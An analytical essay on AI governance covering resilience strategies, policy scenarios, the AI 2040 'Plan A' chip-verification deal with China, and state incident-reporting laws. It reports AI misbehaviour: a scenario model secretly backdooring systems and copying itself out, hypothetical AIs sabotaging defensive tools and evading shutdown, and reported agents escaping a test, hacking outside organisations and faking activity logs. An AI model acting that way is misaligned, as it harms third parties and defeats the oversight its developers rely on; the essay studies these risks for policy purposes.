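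Narayanan and Kapoor find the history of software security more encouraging. Tools that automatically search programs for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such transitions are painful, and recall that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, and for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products.

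Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and allocate money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to run early warning systems and spread information quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor weaken their own proposal by admitting that American state capacity "has been hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism." A veto point is a stage at which someone can block a decision, and proceduralism is the habit of adding steps that officials must complete before they can act. At the time of writing, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They think this is why executive action looks tempting, since a president can invoke the Defense Production Act without waiting for anyone else.

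So their preferred policy depends more on ordinary government institutions than nonproliferation does, and they say those institutions work badly. They still lean toward fixing them, because that would also help with later technologies and with democracy in general. Those benefits are a good reason to want better government, but they don't make it more likely to come in time.

One advantage of resilience in a weak state is that partial success still helps. Suppose twenty organizations hold a dangerous model, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping it secure. The chance that none of them leaks it is only about 36 percent (0.95^20). But if 80 percent of hospitals repair their software, those hospitals are safer whatever the rest do. These numbers are invented, and the comparison works only for harms that stay local, whereas an engineered disease may spread beyond the unprotected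 city where it starts.

### Defenses against a superintelligence

Vitalik Buterin would rely on resilience even if superintelligence arrived quickly. He argues that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, although the same scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If one AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest AI should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

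Buterin's main biological defenses are cleaner air, continuous testing and new treatments to strengthen the immune system. Filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light would clean the air in buildings. People would learn within hours that they were infected, and tests would also check the environment for unfamiliar viral sequences. Buterin estimates that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid quarantine by 3 and stronger immunity by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and thinks a reduction of that size would stop even measles from spreading.

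Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, by the usual textbook estimate, and an outbreak shrinks only when that number falls below one. An 18-fold reduction would just about achieve this, but a tenfold reduction would leave 1.2 to 1.8 new infections per case. The defenses would also have to reach nearly every building. Buterin thinks imperfect defenses might still be enough, because a good chance that an attack would even partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

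These defenses also require that local authorities outside the hostile AI's control run physical security, that the AI can't hack every country's defenses at once, and that it doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare.

Buterin expects defenders to eventually win against hackers, because developers with good AI tools could find the flaws in their code before releasing it. He admits many security experts are less optimistic. He also wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. Getting this to everyone would take too long, so he would accept protecting politicians, civil servants and certain corporate staff first.

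Software developers, rival AI companies and local communities do most of the building in this scenario, but the state still has a considerable role. Buterin supports transparency rules for AI companies, public investment in widely available AI, and a treaty to regulate the most advanced hardware. He insists that the treaty cover military projects, which would be among the hardest for outsiders to inspect. He also hopes governments will choose locally developed security technology instead of all depending on one contractor.

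Buterin assumes that others stay close enough behind the leading company to defend themselves, not that oversight of that company is effective. His plan would therefore fail if one developer got far ahead, and a government could cause that itself. The merger in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, removes the rivals who might have built independent defenses.

### Who can trust the defensive tools?

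Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so there is no loyal AI to put on people's devices. The commenter abramdemski argued more broadly that all the defensive technology would come from AI, and that the best AIs in this story are working together. If a defense could stop their takeover, they might fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Hundreds of AI companies might not help, since they would train their models on similar data with similar methods.

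In Kokotajlo's own version, no independent developer remains to build the protective devices if every superintelligence is misaligned and the first ones have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business. The misaligned AIs would then sabotage any devices that threatened their plans.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organization Forethought, thought that sabotage might expose the AIs. A company could ask its model for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for theirs. If a brilliant idea appeared only on the experts' list, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could retrain the model. Kokotajlo answered that outside experts could also list ten good ways for OpenAI to prevent a concentration of power, and OpenAI might be doing none of them, but this wouldn't produce a consensus that OpenAI was evil. The AIs could fund many impressive defensive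 projects and neglect the few that mattered.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, objected that a company's staff have far more power over their AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its model and wanted the defenses. He was imagining a company whose leaders trusted the model while a few junior employees were worried.

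Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far an aligned AI could safely lag behind the leader. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind would lose. Davidson thought six months was acceptable, because a hostile AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. If Davidson is right, governments would have time to use the second-best AI, provided they knew which one to trust.

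Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if defense is possible, that building a single dominant AI isn't the only path, and that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology. He wants international coordination to regulate AGI development. He mainly disagreed with Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over pursuing attackers, saying that societies hunt murderers because they can't put everyone in body armor.

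In the same discussion, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI naturally keeps up with harmful AI, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. His example shows that people don't always build the defenses they could, though one case doesn't refute Buterin. Governments could pay for defenses that the market neglects, but they would first have to notice the need.

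### Two sets of futures for policymakers

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each, so governments can succeed in one and fail in another. The scenarios vary by whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one actor dominates. They are meant to help officials test policies. Most run to about 2029 or 2032.

| Scenario | What governments do | What contains the harm, or fails to |
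|---|---|---|
| Plateau | They leave open-weight models largely alone | Slow progress and private defenses in one ending; in the other, bans arrive after attackers already have the weights |
| Big AI | The US restricts open models, and Europe regulates American companies | European alternatives in one ending; in the other, the companies withdraw and Europe has no good substitute |
| Diplomacy | An American agency tests a model and approves its release | A small breach scares governments into cooperating, though cooperation later weakens in one ending |
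| Arms race | The US and China run secret projects | Neither side can verify what the other is doing, which leads to war or a nuclear standoff |
| Take-off | Officials join company boards but see less than the companies have | Emergency measures stop one attack, but in one ending most AIs were never aligned |

Plateau comes closest to the world that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In its better ending, AI progress stalls, large companies and essential services adopt good defenses, and people have time to adapt. No government needs to control an AI company. In the other ending, the leading developer makes an unexpected advance and policymakers overlook its significance. A rival publishes a comparable model, and a research collective removes its safeguards. The United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of such models within months. This is fast for legislation, but by then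 nobody can retrieve the weights.

Diplomacy shows how oversight can fail even when a company cooperates. Around the start of 2027, the leading company voluntarily gives its model, Nova, to CAISI, the US testing body. CAISI asks for a delay, gets it, and conditionally approves a staged release in September. But Nova had secretly put backdoors in the company's internal systems months earlier, while helping its engineers with security. A test of the model alone could easily miss them. After the release, Nova uses a backdoor to copy itself to outside servers, where it steals about $140,000 before a nonprofit's researchers spot the signs. The better ending, with an international licensing system, depends on luck, because the incident has to be large enough to frighten governments and small enough to survive.

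In Take-off, the government is close to the leading company but still poorly informed. Officials sit on its board and the National Security Agency vets its staff, but the company has abilities that most government departments have never seen. When terrorists release an engineered virus at an airport, intelligence agencies detect the plot, officials cancel flights in time, and a strict lockdown contains the outbreak. Governments then require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings and expand wastewater monitoring. These measures resemble Buterin's defenses, but governments adopt them after the attack. Governments also can't use them to find out whether the AIs that run the economy are aligned.

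The Centre for Future Generations' answer about oversight therefore varies by scenario. Adapting without much control of the companies works reasonably well when AI stays limited or users can switch suppliers. When AI takes over its own development, the outcome depends mostly on whether the systems happen to share human goals, and governments have little influence over that.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) deliberately leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government. Departments are supposed to test a proposed policy in each future, which would be harder if the futures already contained one. The office worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the ministry responsible for technology, and the report gives no probabilities.

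One of its key findings is that AI could cause serious, potentially existential harm without government intervention. The scenarios include no British intervention, so they can't show how much of that harm a British policy would prevent. For the same reason, the milder scenarios aren't evidence that Britain could safely do nothing.

Two of the scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, bear on the hope that slow progress gives society time to adapt. In both, AI capability scores 1 on a five-point scale by 2030. But Slow Burn scores 4 for security, because defenses generally keep pace with attacks and organizations limit what AI systems may do. Open Frontier scores 2. Powerful open-weight models are widely available there, attackers outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown. Western regulations have little influence on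 the leading Chinese developers. The scores are expert judgments, but Open Frontier describes a plausible future in which AI progress slows and society still fails to adapt. It also has the open models and broad competition that Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favor.

The two middle scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, depend on governments outside Britain. In both, the US government controls the direction and uses of the leading AI companies through various policies, without taking full ownership. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents have also pushed allied countries to agree on safety standards, although compliance is hard to verify. In Transformation Economy, AI systems are still generally safe, but two American companies dominate the market and international cooperation has largely broken down.

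The fifth scenario, Take-Off, has no such protection. The United States controls access to the leading systems, but China is close behind, safety is a low priority, and the AIs have hidden goals and significant control over critical systems. In all three of the more advanced futures, the most important companies are American, so a British minister who wanted to restrain them would have to persuade the US government to do it.

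## What happens in a scenario where governments act in time?

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, an American president decides to slow AI down and persuades China to do the same, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario in July 2026, recommends this course and considers it plausible enough to aim for.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains its ground rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario assumes that America has unusual foresight and makes only good choices. Every other country behaves as the team thinks it would in reality, and tries to thwart America when it has a reason to. The scenario therefore takes America's willingness to act for granted but has to explain why China would cooperate.

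### From a weak law to a deal with China

In the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the act matters but leaves the companies in a race. By 2028, AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. The winner, who isn't named, carries out the AI policy they campaigned on.

The new president has five broad options. Plan D is to race ahead, Plan C is to slow down a little while staying ahead of China, and Plan B is to sabotage China's program to gain time. Plan A is a slowdown that both countries can verify, and Plan S is an indefinite halt. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated how most of these plans would turn out if the United States tried them from early 2029, and five of the six estimated how likely each plan was to happen. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consulting firm, collects the estimates.

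| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C, with domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C, with the leading company slowing itself | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
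| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is very unsure of the precise numbers but confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The comparison gives no figures for Plan S, a halt, which the authors think might be better than Plan A. They concede that a halt is simpler, so well-meaning regulators without much expertise would be less likely to botch it. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done by then.

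In 2029, the president proposes cooperation and China accepts. Chinese leaders in the story already worry about lost jobs, social unrest and AI that nobody controls, and they fear what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. They are behind, so an enforced tie would suit them. Most of the world joins the agreement by the end of the year, in a body called the Consortium.

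All new training runs stop while the two countries set up inspections. Research restarts in 2030 under a cap on model capabilities, which both countries raise together. In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, they hold the cap there. They spend the next few years working out how to make AI trustworthy, and in 2040 they let it advance toward superintelligence.

In the current version of the text, the American economy still grows by about 50 percent in 2032 alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that any realistic scenario could include such a year. With far less growth, the verification scheme could still work, but the government could not make the generous payments to citizens that help maintain public support.

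### Counting chips and watching data centers

The first step in the deal is to count computing power, which is easier for inspectors than judging whether a model is safe. Owners of large data centers and their suppliers, including chip factories, publicly declare their big purchases and sales. The first declarations cover companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as the unit of computing power. Within a year, the count includes every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100s.

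Officials can't trace about 1 percent of the chips sold, mostly because smugglers didn't record their customers or owners retired the chips. According to Hamamoto, analysts find half of these in data centers visible in satellite images. The two governments then offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the team expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the current text of the scenario, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. With either figure, the team assumes that some cheating will succeed. It calculates that a country using the missing 1.5 percent for a secret military project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan has to be completed in about that time.

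New chips are easier to control because few companies design them and few factories make them. The factories would ship only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check this. Alexander's comparison with the regulated factories that make Xanax works best here. But a drug regulator enforces its own country's law on domestic companies, and it doesn't have to admit a rival's officials who may also be spies.

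The two countries then move nearly all their chips to licensed data centers, which Alexander calls "whitesites." Each side sends auditors to the other's sites and installs devices that monitor what the chips are doing.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that there would be two types of data center. One would only run finished models for customers, and their conversations with the models would stay as private as they are now. Limits on the connections between chips would make training there extremely inefficient. The other would do research and training and publish everything it did. Inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Switzerland and Singapore would make sure the records were complete.

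Kokotajlo proposes total research transparency as an answer to the shortage of expertise in government. He points out that a regulator is "just a few people," who may lack expertise or come under the influence of the companies. If every training run were public, academics, rival companies and foreign governments could all study it and warn of dangers. Congress and the courts could also see what values a company had given its models. Regulators would find it harder to hide that they had punished one company for conduct they ignored in another.

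The last part of the plan covers what happens if the deal fails. By then the world would have built far more data centers, so a new race would go faster than the old one. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. For that reason, the plan would let the United States and China each destroy the other's new data centers with built-in kill switches.

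In case the switches don't work, China would build its new data centers in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country could easily seize the other's machines, so the owners would presumably wreck them first. Kokotajlo calls this a "very dumb, non-technical mechanism," but thinks it would be less likely than missile strikes on data centers to start a world war.

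### What nobody has built yet

Much of this equipment doesn't exist. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years, and says he has recommended grants to groups working on it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an interview with Kokotajlo, report an initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data center. These costs are small compared with what companies spend on data centers.

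Friedman is less optimistic. He reports that the project's own assessment rates core work as not started or not on track. That work includes physical inspection, large-scale monitoring, and ways to prevent tampering with the reports or extracting secrets through the monitoring equipment. The scenario nevertheless goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

These two accounts are compatible, because a device could work in a laboratory in 2028 long before Chinese and American officials both trust a system installed in thousands of buildings. A one-page summary added in September 2026 allows for some delay by keeping training paused while engineers develop better verification. But during that pause, the two governments would have to rely on declarations, satellite images and visits, while the companies lost money every week.

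The legal and administrative parts are also missing. The scheme needs a license for owning large numbers of chips, a right of entry for foreign inspectors, and a body that can settle disputes between the two countries. These may take longer than the hardware, and money would do less to speed them up.

### The authors' odds

The five authors' separate guesses for Plan A ranged from 3 to 15 percent, and all five consider Plan D the most likely path. In late July, Rodriguez and Cox gave a slightly higher range of 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. By early August, according to the Lawfare interviewer, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 percent to 18 percent and lowered the one for Plan D from 30 percent to 20. He did so after AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He was also encouraged that about 1,000 AI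 company employees had signed a petition for the government to be able to slow AI development.

Friedman cites an estimate from the project's own analysis that a signed deal has roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that is right, the chance that the deal is signed and lasts a decade in good condition is about 2 to 8 percent (0.03 × 0.52 to 0.15 × 0.52). The two estimates may define the deal differently, so this range is rough.

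The history of arms control partly supports the pessimism. Alexander notes that START and New START, the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, and that New START expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted about two years. Plan A would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 before AI advances toward superintelligence in 2040.

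Even a deal that lasts might not be enough. Kokotajlo told interviewers he sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. Still, Plan A's low probability of adoption isn't a reason to reject it, because if the table is even roughly right, moving the United States from Plan D to Plan A would nearly triple the chance of avoiding a takeover.

### Starting at home

Kokotajlo told Lawfare he regrets that almost nothing important happens in the plot until the deal with China. He said serious domestic regulation should probably come first. He thinks Americans want regulation for reasons unrelated to China, and that China would be more likely to join a system that already worked. He therefore disagrees with officials who distrust China and say the United States can't restrain its companies until China does the same.

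In August 2026, the team published tentative proposals for domestic rules, which Hamamoto summarizes:

- a temporary pause on making the most capable models better, including models that stay inside a company
- minimum shares of compute for serving customers (perhaps 70 percent) and for safety work that the companies publish (perhaps 25 percent)
- a limit on which models may automate AI research, such as only those that finished training at least nine months earlier
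- a maximum level of risk, with outside assessors to enforce it

The authors also argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and leaked methods.

The proposals take different amounts of expertise to enforce. For the nine-month rule, an inspector mainly needs to know which model a company is using and when its training ended. The compute shares require good records and someone who can spot false ones. The limit on risk is much harder to enforce, because assessors would have to measure the risk, which specialists can't yet do reliably. A government with a small technical staff would do better to start with the nine-month rule and the compute shares.

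At a Senate hearing in September, Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency and for companies to use less of their compute for AI research. He cited estimates that the leading developers use about half for this, and suggested about 10 percent instead. Congress could consider both ideas without waiting for China.

### Can the two governments do it?

Because Friedman thinks state capacity is specific to each task, he criticizes Plan A for giving the United States and China each other's strengths as well as their own. In the scenario, the American president quickly compels private companies, reorganizes their data centers and commits the country to a decade of inspections. In reality, Congress controls laws and spending, the courts hear property claims, and the Senate has to consent to formal treaties. The scenario also makes China about as open to auditors as an American company might be.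 Friedman doubts that the Communist Party would accept this even if it fully understood the dangers of AI, because it also cares about secrecy and having its own technology.

He also questions whether any deal could satisfy both sides. China gets access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington would find hardest to accept. If the United States kept a large lead, China would see the deal as containment. Inspectors can detect violations, but both countries would still need terms they consider worth keeping.

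*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* gives the team's main answer on China. It argues that the present course is terrible for China and that Chinese leaders will realize this as American AI improves. This reasonably explains why China might want some deal, but not why it would accept this one, with foreign auditors in its data centers, rather than a looser agreement or a bigger program of its own.

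The plan is somewhat less demanding because each country would regulate its own companies, so nobody would have to create a world regulator from nothing. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, also thinks the plan would still be useful if carried out only partly or rather badly, because verification and strong transparency would already achieve a good deal (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*).

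Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited visits to civilian data centers, and concessions that either side could reverse. He supports research on verification and a stronger domestic regulator, as the scenario does. His main objection is to how suddenly the scenario moves in 2029, when a nearly complete system appears within a year of an election.

### Who decides when the experts disagree?

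Suppose that in 2032 a French company publishes a new training method. Most outside researchers who study it think it is harmless, but a respected minority thinks it would let models conceal their reasoning. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators want to wait, and the company is already using it. Total research transparency would give everyone the evidence, but somebody would still have to make a decision that was binding on the company before the method spread.

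Friedman argues that outside evaluators can reduce the technical knowledge an agency needs, but they don't give it legal authority, a procedure for settling disputes or a means of enforcement. Séb Krier, a critic who once worked for the British government, noticed that an appendix suggests turning to the courts when a regulator does a bad job. He called this a reinvention of judicial review.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gave a partial answer by comparing the deal to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when their staffs were in constant contact despite mutual suspicion. Hundreds of officials in each government would settle questions as they arose. This is more realistic than expecting a treaty to foresee every new training method. But those officials would need to understand the technology well enough to negotiate over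 it, and outside evaluators were supposed to make up for the lack of such people.

The decisions could also be urgent. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that both compute and forbidden methods would accumulate during the slowdown. Companies would have to publish each new algorithm, and the Consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. Publication would help evaluators, but it would also mean that a country or company that broke the rules could adopt all the banned methods at once and might reach superintelligence within a week.

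The scenario's defense is the kill switches, which would remove most of the extra compute. Friedman replies that data centers this exposed could tempt a country to strike early, or lead it to destroy them over a false alarm. Another reader, Kyle Corbitt, couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if they were put there because Canada was a "soft target" for the United States. Zvi thinks good economic terms would win the voters over.

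### Too much power for the state?

Krier is more worried that a government could carry out the plan than that it would fail to. He thinks a small elite would decide which research to allow and how much compute and robotics the world could have, much as in central planning. He also thinks the authors fear companies too much and states too little, since most past horrors depended on the machinery of the state. The inspections would catch a country that broke the deal but wouldn't stop a government from abusing its new powers. He would rather rely on trial and error, except for a few risks such as biological weapons.

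*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that there would be a central planner. Private companies would still build AI and try different ways to align it, while regulators banned only the most dangerous practices. More companies and countries would reach the frontier, and ten extra years would leave more room for trial and error. The response also argues that the American government already has the power Krier fears, since officials could look inside data centers if they wanted to and the president could use the Defense Production Act to take over a company "whenever he pleases."

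The first half of this reply is fairly convincing, because publishing the research would spread knowledge well beyond the state. The second half overstates what a president can do. In *AI 2027*, two members of the same team warned that using that act against resistant executives would be a political and legal nightmare. And if officials could already see what happened in data centers whenever they chose to look, many of Plan A's mechanisms would be needed only to reassure China. Krier's concern about abuse also remains, because a public record reveals abuse but doesn't necessarily stop it.

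### If the danger isn't real

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found the whole website so implausible that he didn't know where to start. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who don't, and said each side struggles to believe the other is serious. Zvi, who quotes him, thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, but agrees that anyone who doubts this should oppose Plan A, because its downsides would be enormous and there would be little danger to justify them.

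Lee's doubts also make the plot less plausible. The president and China's leaders must all be convinced enough of the danger by 2029 to halt one of the world's most valuable industries. If people who write about AI for a living still disagree this deeply in 2026, politicians who know less may disagree for longer. The scenario assumes that events will persuade them, and an alarming incident could do so quickly. But leaders who agreed that AI was dangerous might still disagree about whether the danger justified halting the industry.

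### What follows from assuming the will to act

Plan A assumes that the American government wants to act, so it can't be evidence that it would. It is more useful as a list of what a willing government would need. A president who became alarmed in January 2029 would want chip records, tested monitoring devices, inspectors, and lawyers who had already drafted the necessary orders. None of these depends on the president's courage, and most would take a year or more to prepare. If Plan A is right about this, a government that puts off these preparations until it wants to act won't be able to act when it decides to.

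The list is probably too short, because the authors chose how well each task would go. Krier complains that it isn't hard to design a scenario that favors a particular outcome. The authors answer that it was very difficult, and that writing out the details often forced them to drop ideas that contradicted other parts of the plan. They also explored branches in which China cheats aggressively or regulators approve a model on the basis of a flawed safety argument. This work tests whether the plan is consistent better than it tests whether American institutions would go along with it.

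Kokotajlo himself wants a tougher test. He told Lawfare about a war game that Japanese officers played before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The player commanding the American side hid his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese one. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming, then lost the real battle in much the same way. In Plan A as written, only foreigners can try to make the plan fail. A similar exercise for it would need people to play the Senate, a federal judge and a company that sues, each trying to do the same.

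## How much can governments see of what happens inside AI companies?

Plan A gives inspectors the right to enter data centers and read the records. In 2026, officials learned about events inside AI companies mainly when somebody chose to tell them, often weeks later. Governments can learn about such events through at least six channels.

| Channel | Who tells whom | What they pass on | How soon |
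|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary briefing | The company tells officials of its choice | Whatever it wants to share | Whenever it likes |
| Legal reporting duty (California) | The company tells the state's emergency office | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days for an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; about every three months for the summaries |
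| Compulsory demand | The company answers a regulator, prosecutor or legislature | The records and testimony that officials ask for | After officials already suspect something |
| Whistleblower | An employee tells officials or the press | What that employee has seen | No deadline |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator tells the company, and often the public | Findings within an agreed scope | When the agreement allows |
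| Victim | The victim tells the authorities or the public | Traces in its own systems | Once it notices |

### What companies have to report

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so reporting duties come from the states. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the idea behind the law is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

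California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential report, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The first covers critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The second summarizes any assessment a large developer has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to a California Legislature analysis. A California State Assembly committee describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

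SB 53 therefore covers internal deployment, but only through a summary of whatever the company decided to assess. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that under duties of this type, where a risk assessment triggers a report, a company has a reason to do the assessment loosely or skip it if no law sets a minimum standard. SB 53 also requires public transparency reports, but only for models that a company releases. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

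The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Arnold and Llerena count four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, so an incident that falls outside one law's definition will probably fall outside all three. When an incident does qualify, the report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

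The Hugging Face breach tested this definition. OpenAI's agents had left a closed test environment and broken into another company's systems, yet Arnold and Llerena thought that arguably no state law required a report. The condition about catastrophic risk seemed the hardest to meet, since the breach caused no injuries and little financial damage. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He said this 16 days before METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a report on the incident. The report found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which bears directly on whether they deceived their developer.

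The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." This is a fair reading of the law, and reports of trivial faults could overwhelm a small office. But an AI system attacking an outside company without instructions is not trivial, and if the law doesn't cover such attacks, the state will mostly receive reports about harm that is already in the news.

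It is also hard to tell whether companies obey the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying." The California Legislature exempted the reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't read them. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only one large frontier developer, OpenAI, from public information. Other companies may have crossed the threshold since.

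OpenAI itself now wants a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would fit that description. The quoted sentence covers only monitoring, so legislators would still need to require companies to report what they find.

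Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or that expose a security failure. A company could send a brief notice first and the details after it had contained the problem. These criteria seem a better test than deception, because officials can rarely establish deception until they have the information the report is supposed to provide.

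Arnold and Llerena expected the EU's AI Office to receive useful safety information once enforcement of the AI Act began. Article 78(5) of the act lets the European Commission and member states share confidential material with other countries that sign a confidentiality agreement, so American officials might learn about problems at an American company from the EU.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, but the company had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed around May 26 that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a cyber evaluation that was misusing an internal system, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A second alert on July 5 revealed that agents had taken over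 that system. OpenAI shut it down, made some repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, though incident leaders didn't yet understand what the messages between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on July 16, without naming a culprit. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, not yet aware of its own role. It found the connection on July 20, after another internal alert led it to some of Hugging Face's login credentials. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on July 21, a day after finding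 the connection, but it might have taken much longer to find it if the victim had been a school with no security team.

The Australian case took longer at every stage. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some data that wasn't public. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of past training and evaluation runs, but OpenAI didn't write to the government until September 10.

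| Event | When the company knew | When the government knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Warning signs from May; its own role on July 20 | No later than the public | Breach on July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, June 18 | By August 12 | Email on September 10; prime minister's office on September 19 | September 24 |
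| Anthropic's models enter three organizations' systems | By July | No later than the public | July |
| Meta's AI systems enter outside organizations' systems | By summer | No later than the public | Summer, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI agent hacks a New South Wales government site, around the start of October | Almost at once, through a new alarm | Within 48 hours of the hack | By October 6 |

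The email reached the Australian government 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it. If Australia had had a rule like California's that covered this incident, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days of identifying it, about two weeks sooner than it did. Only better monitoring could have shortened the longer delay before OpenAI discovered the breach.

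OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why OpenAI hadn't gone directly to ministers, he said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts. OpenAI now promises to notify the affected organization immediately, even with partial information. The New South Wales case suggests it can do this when its alarms work.

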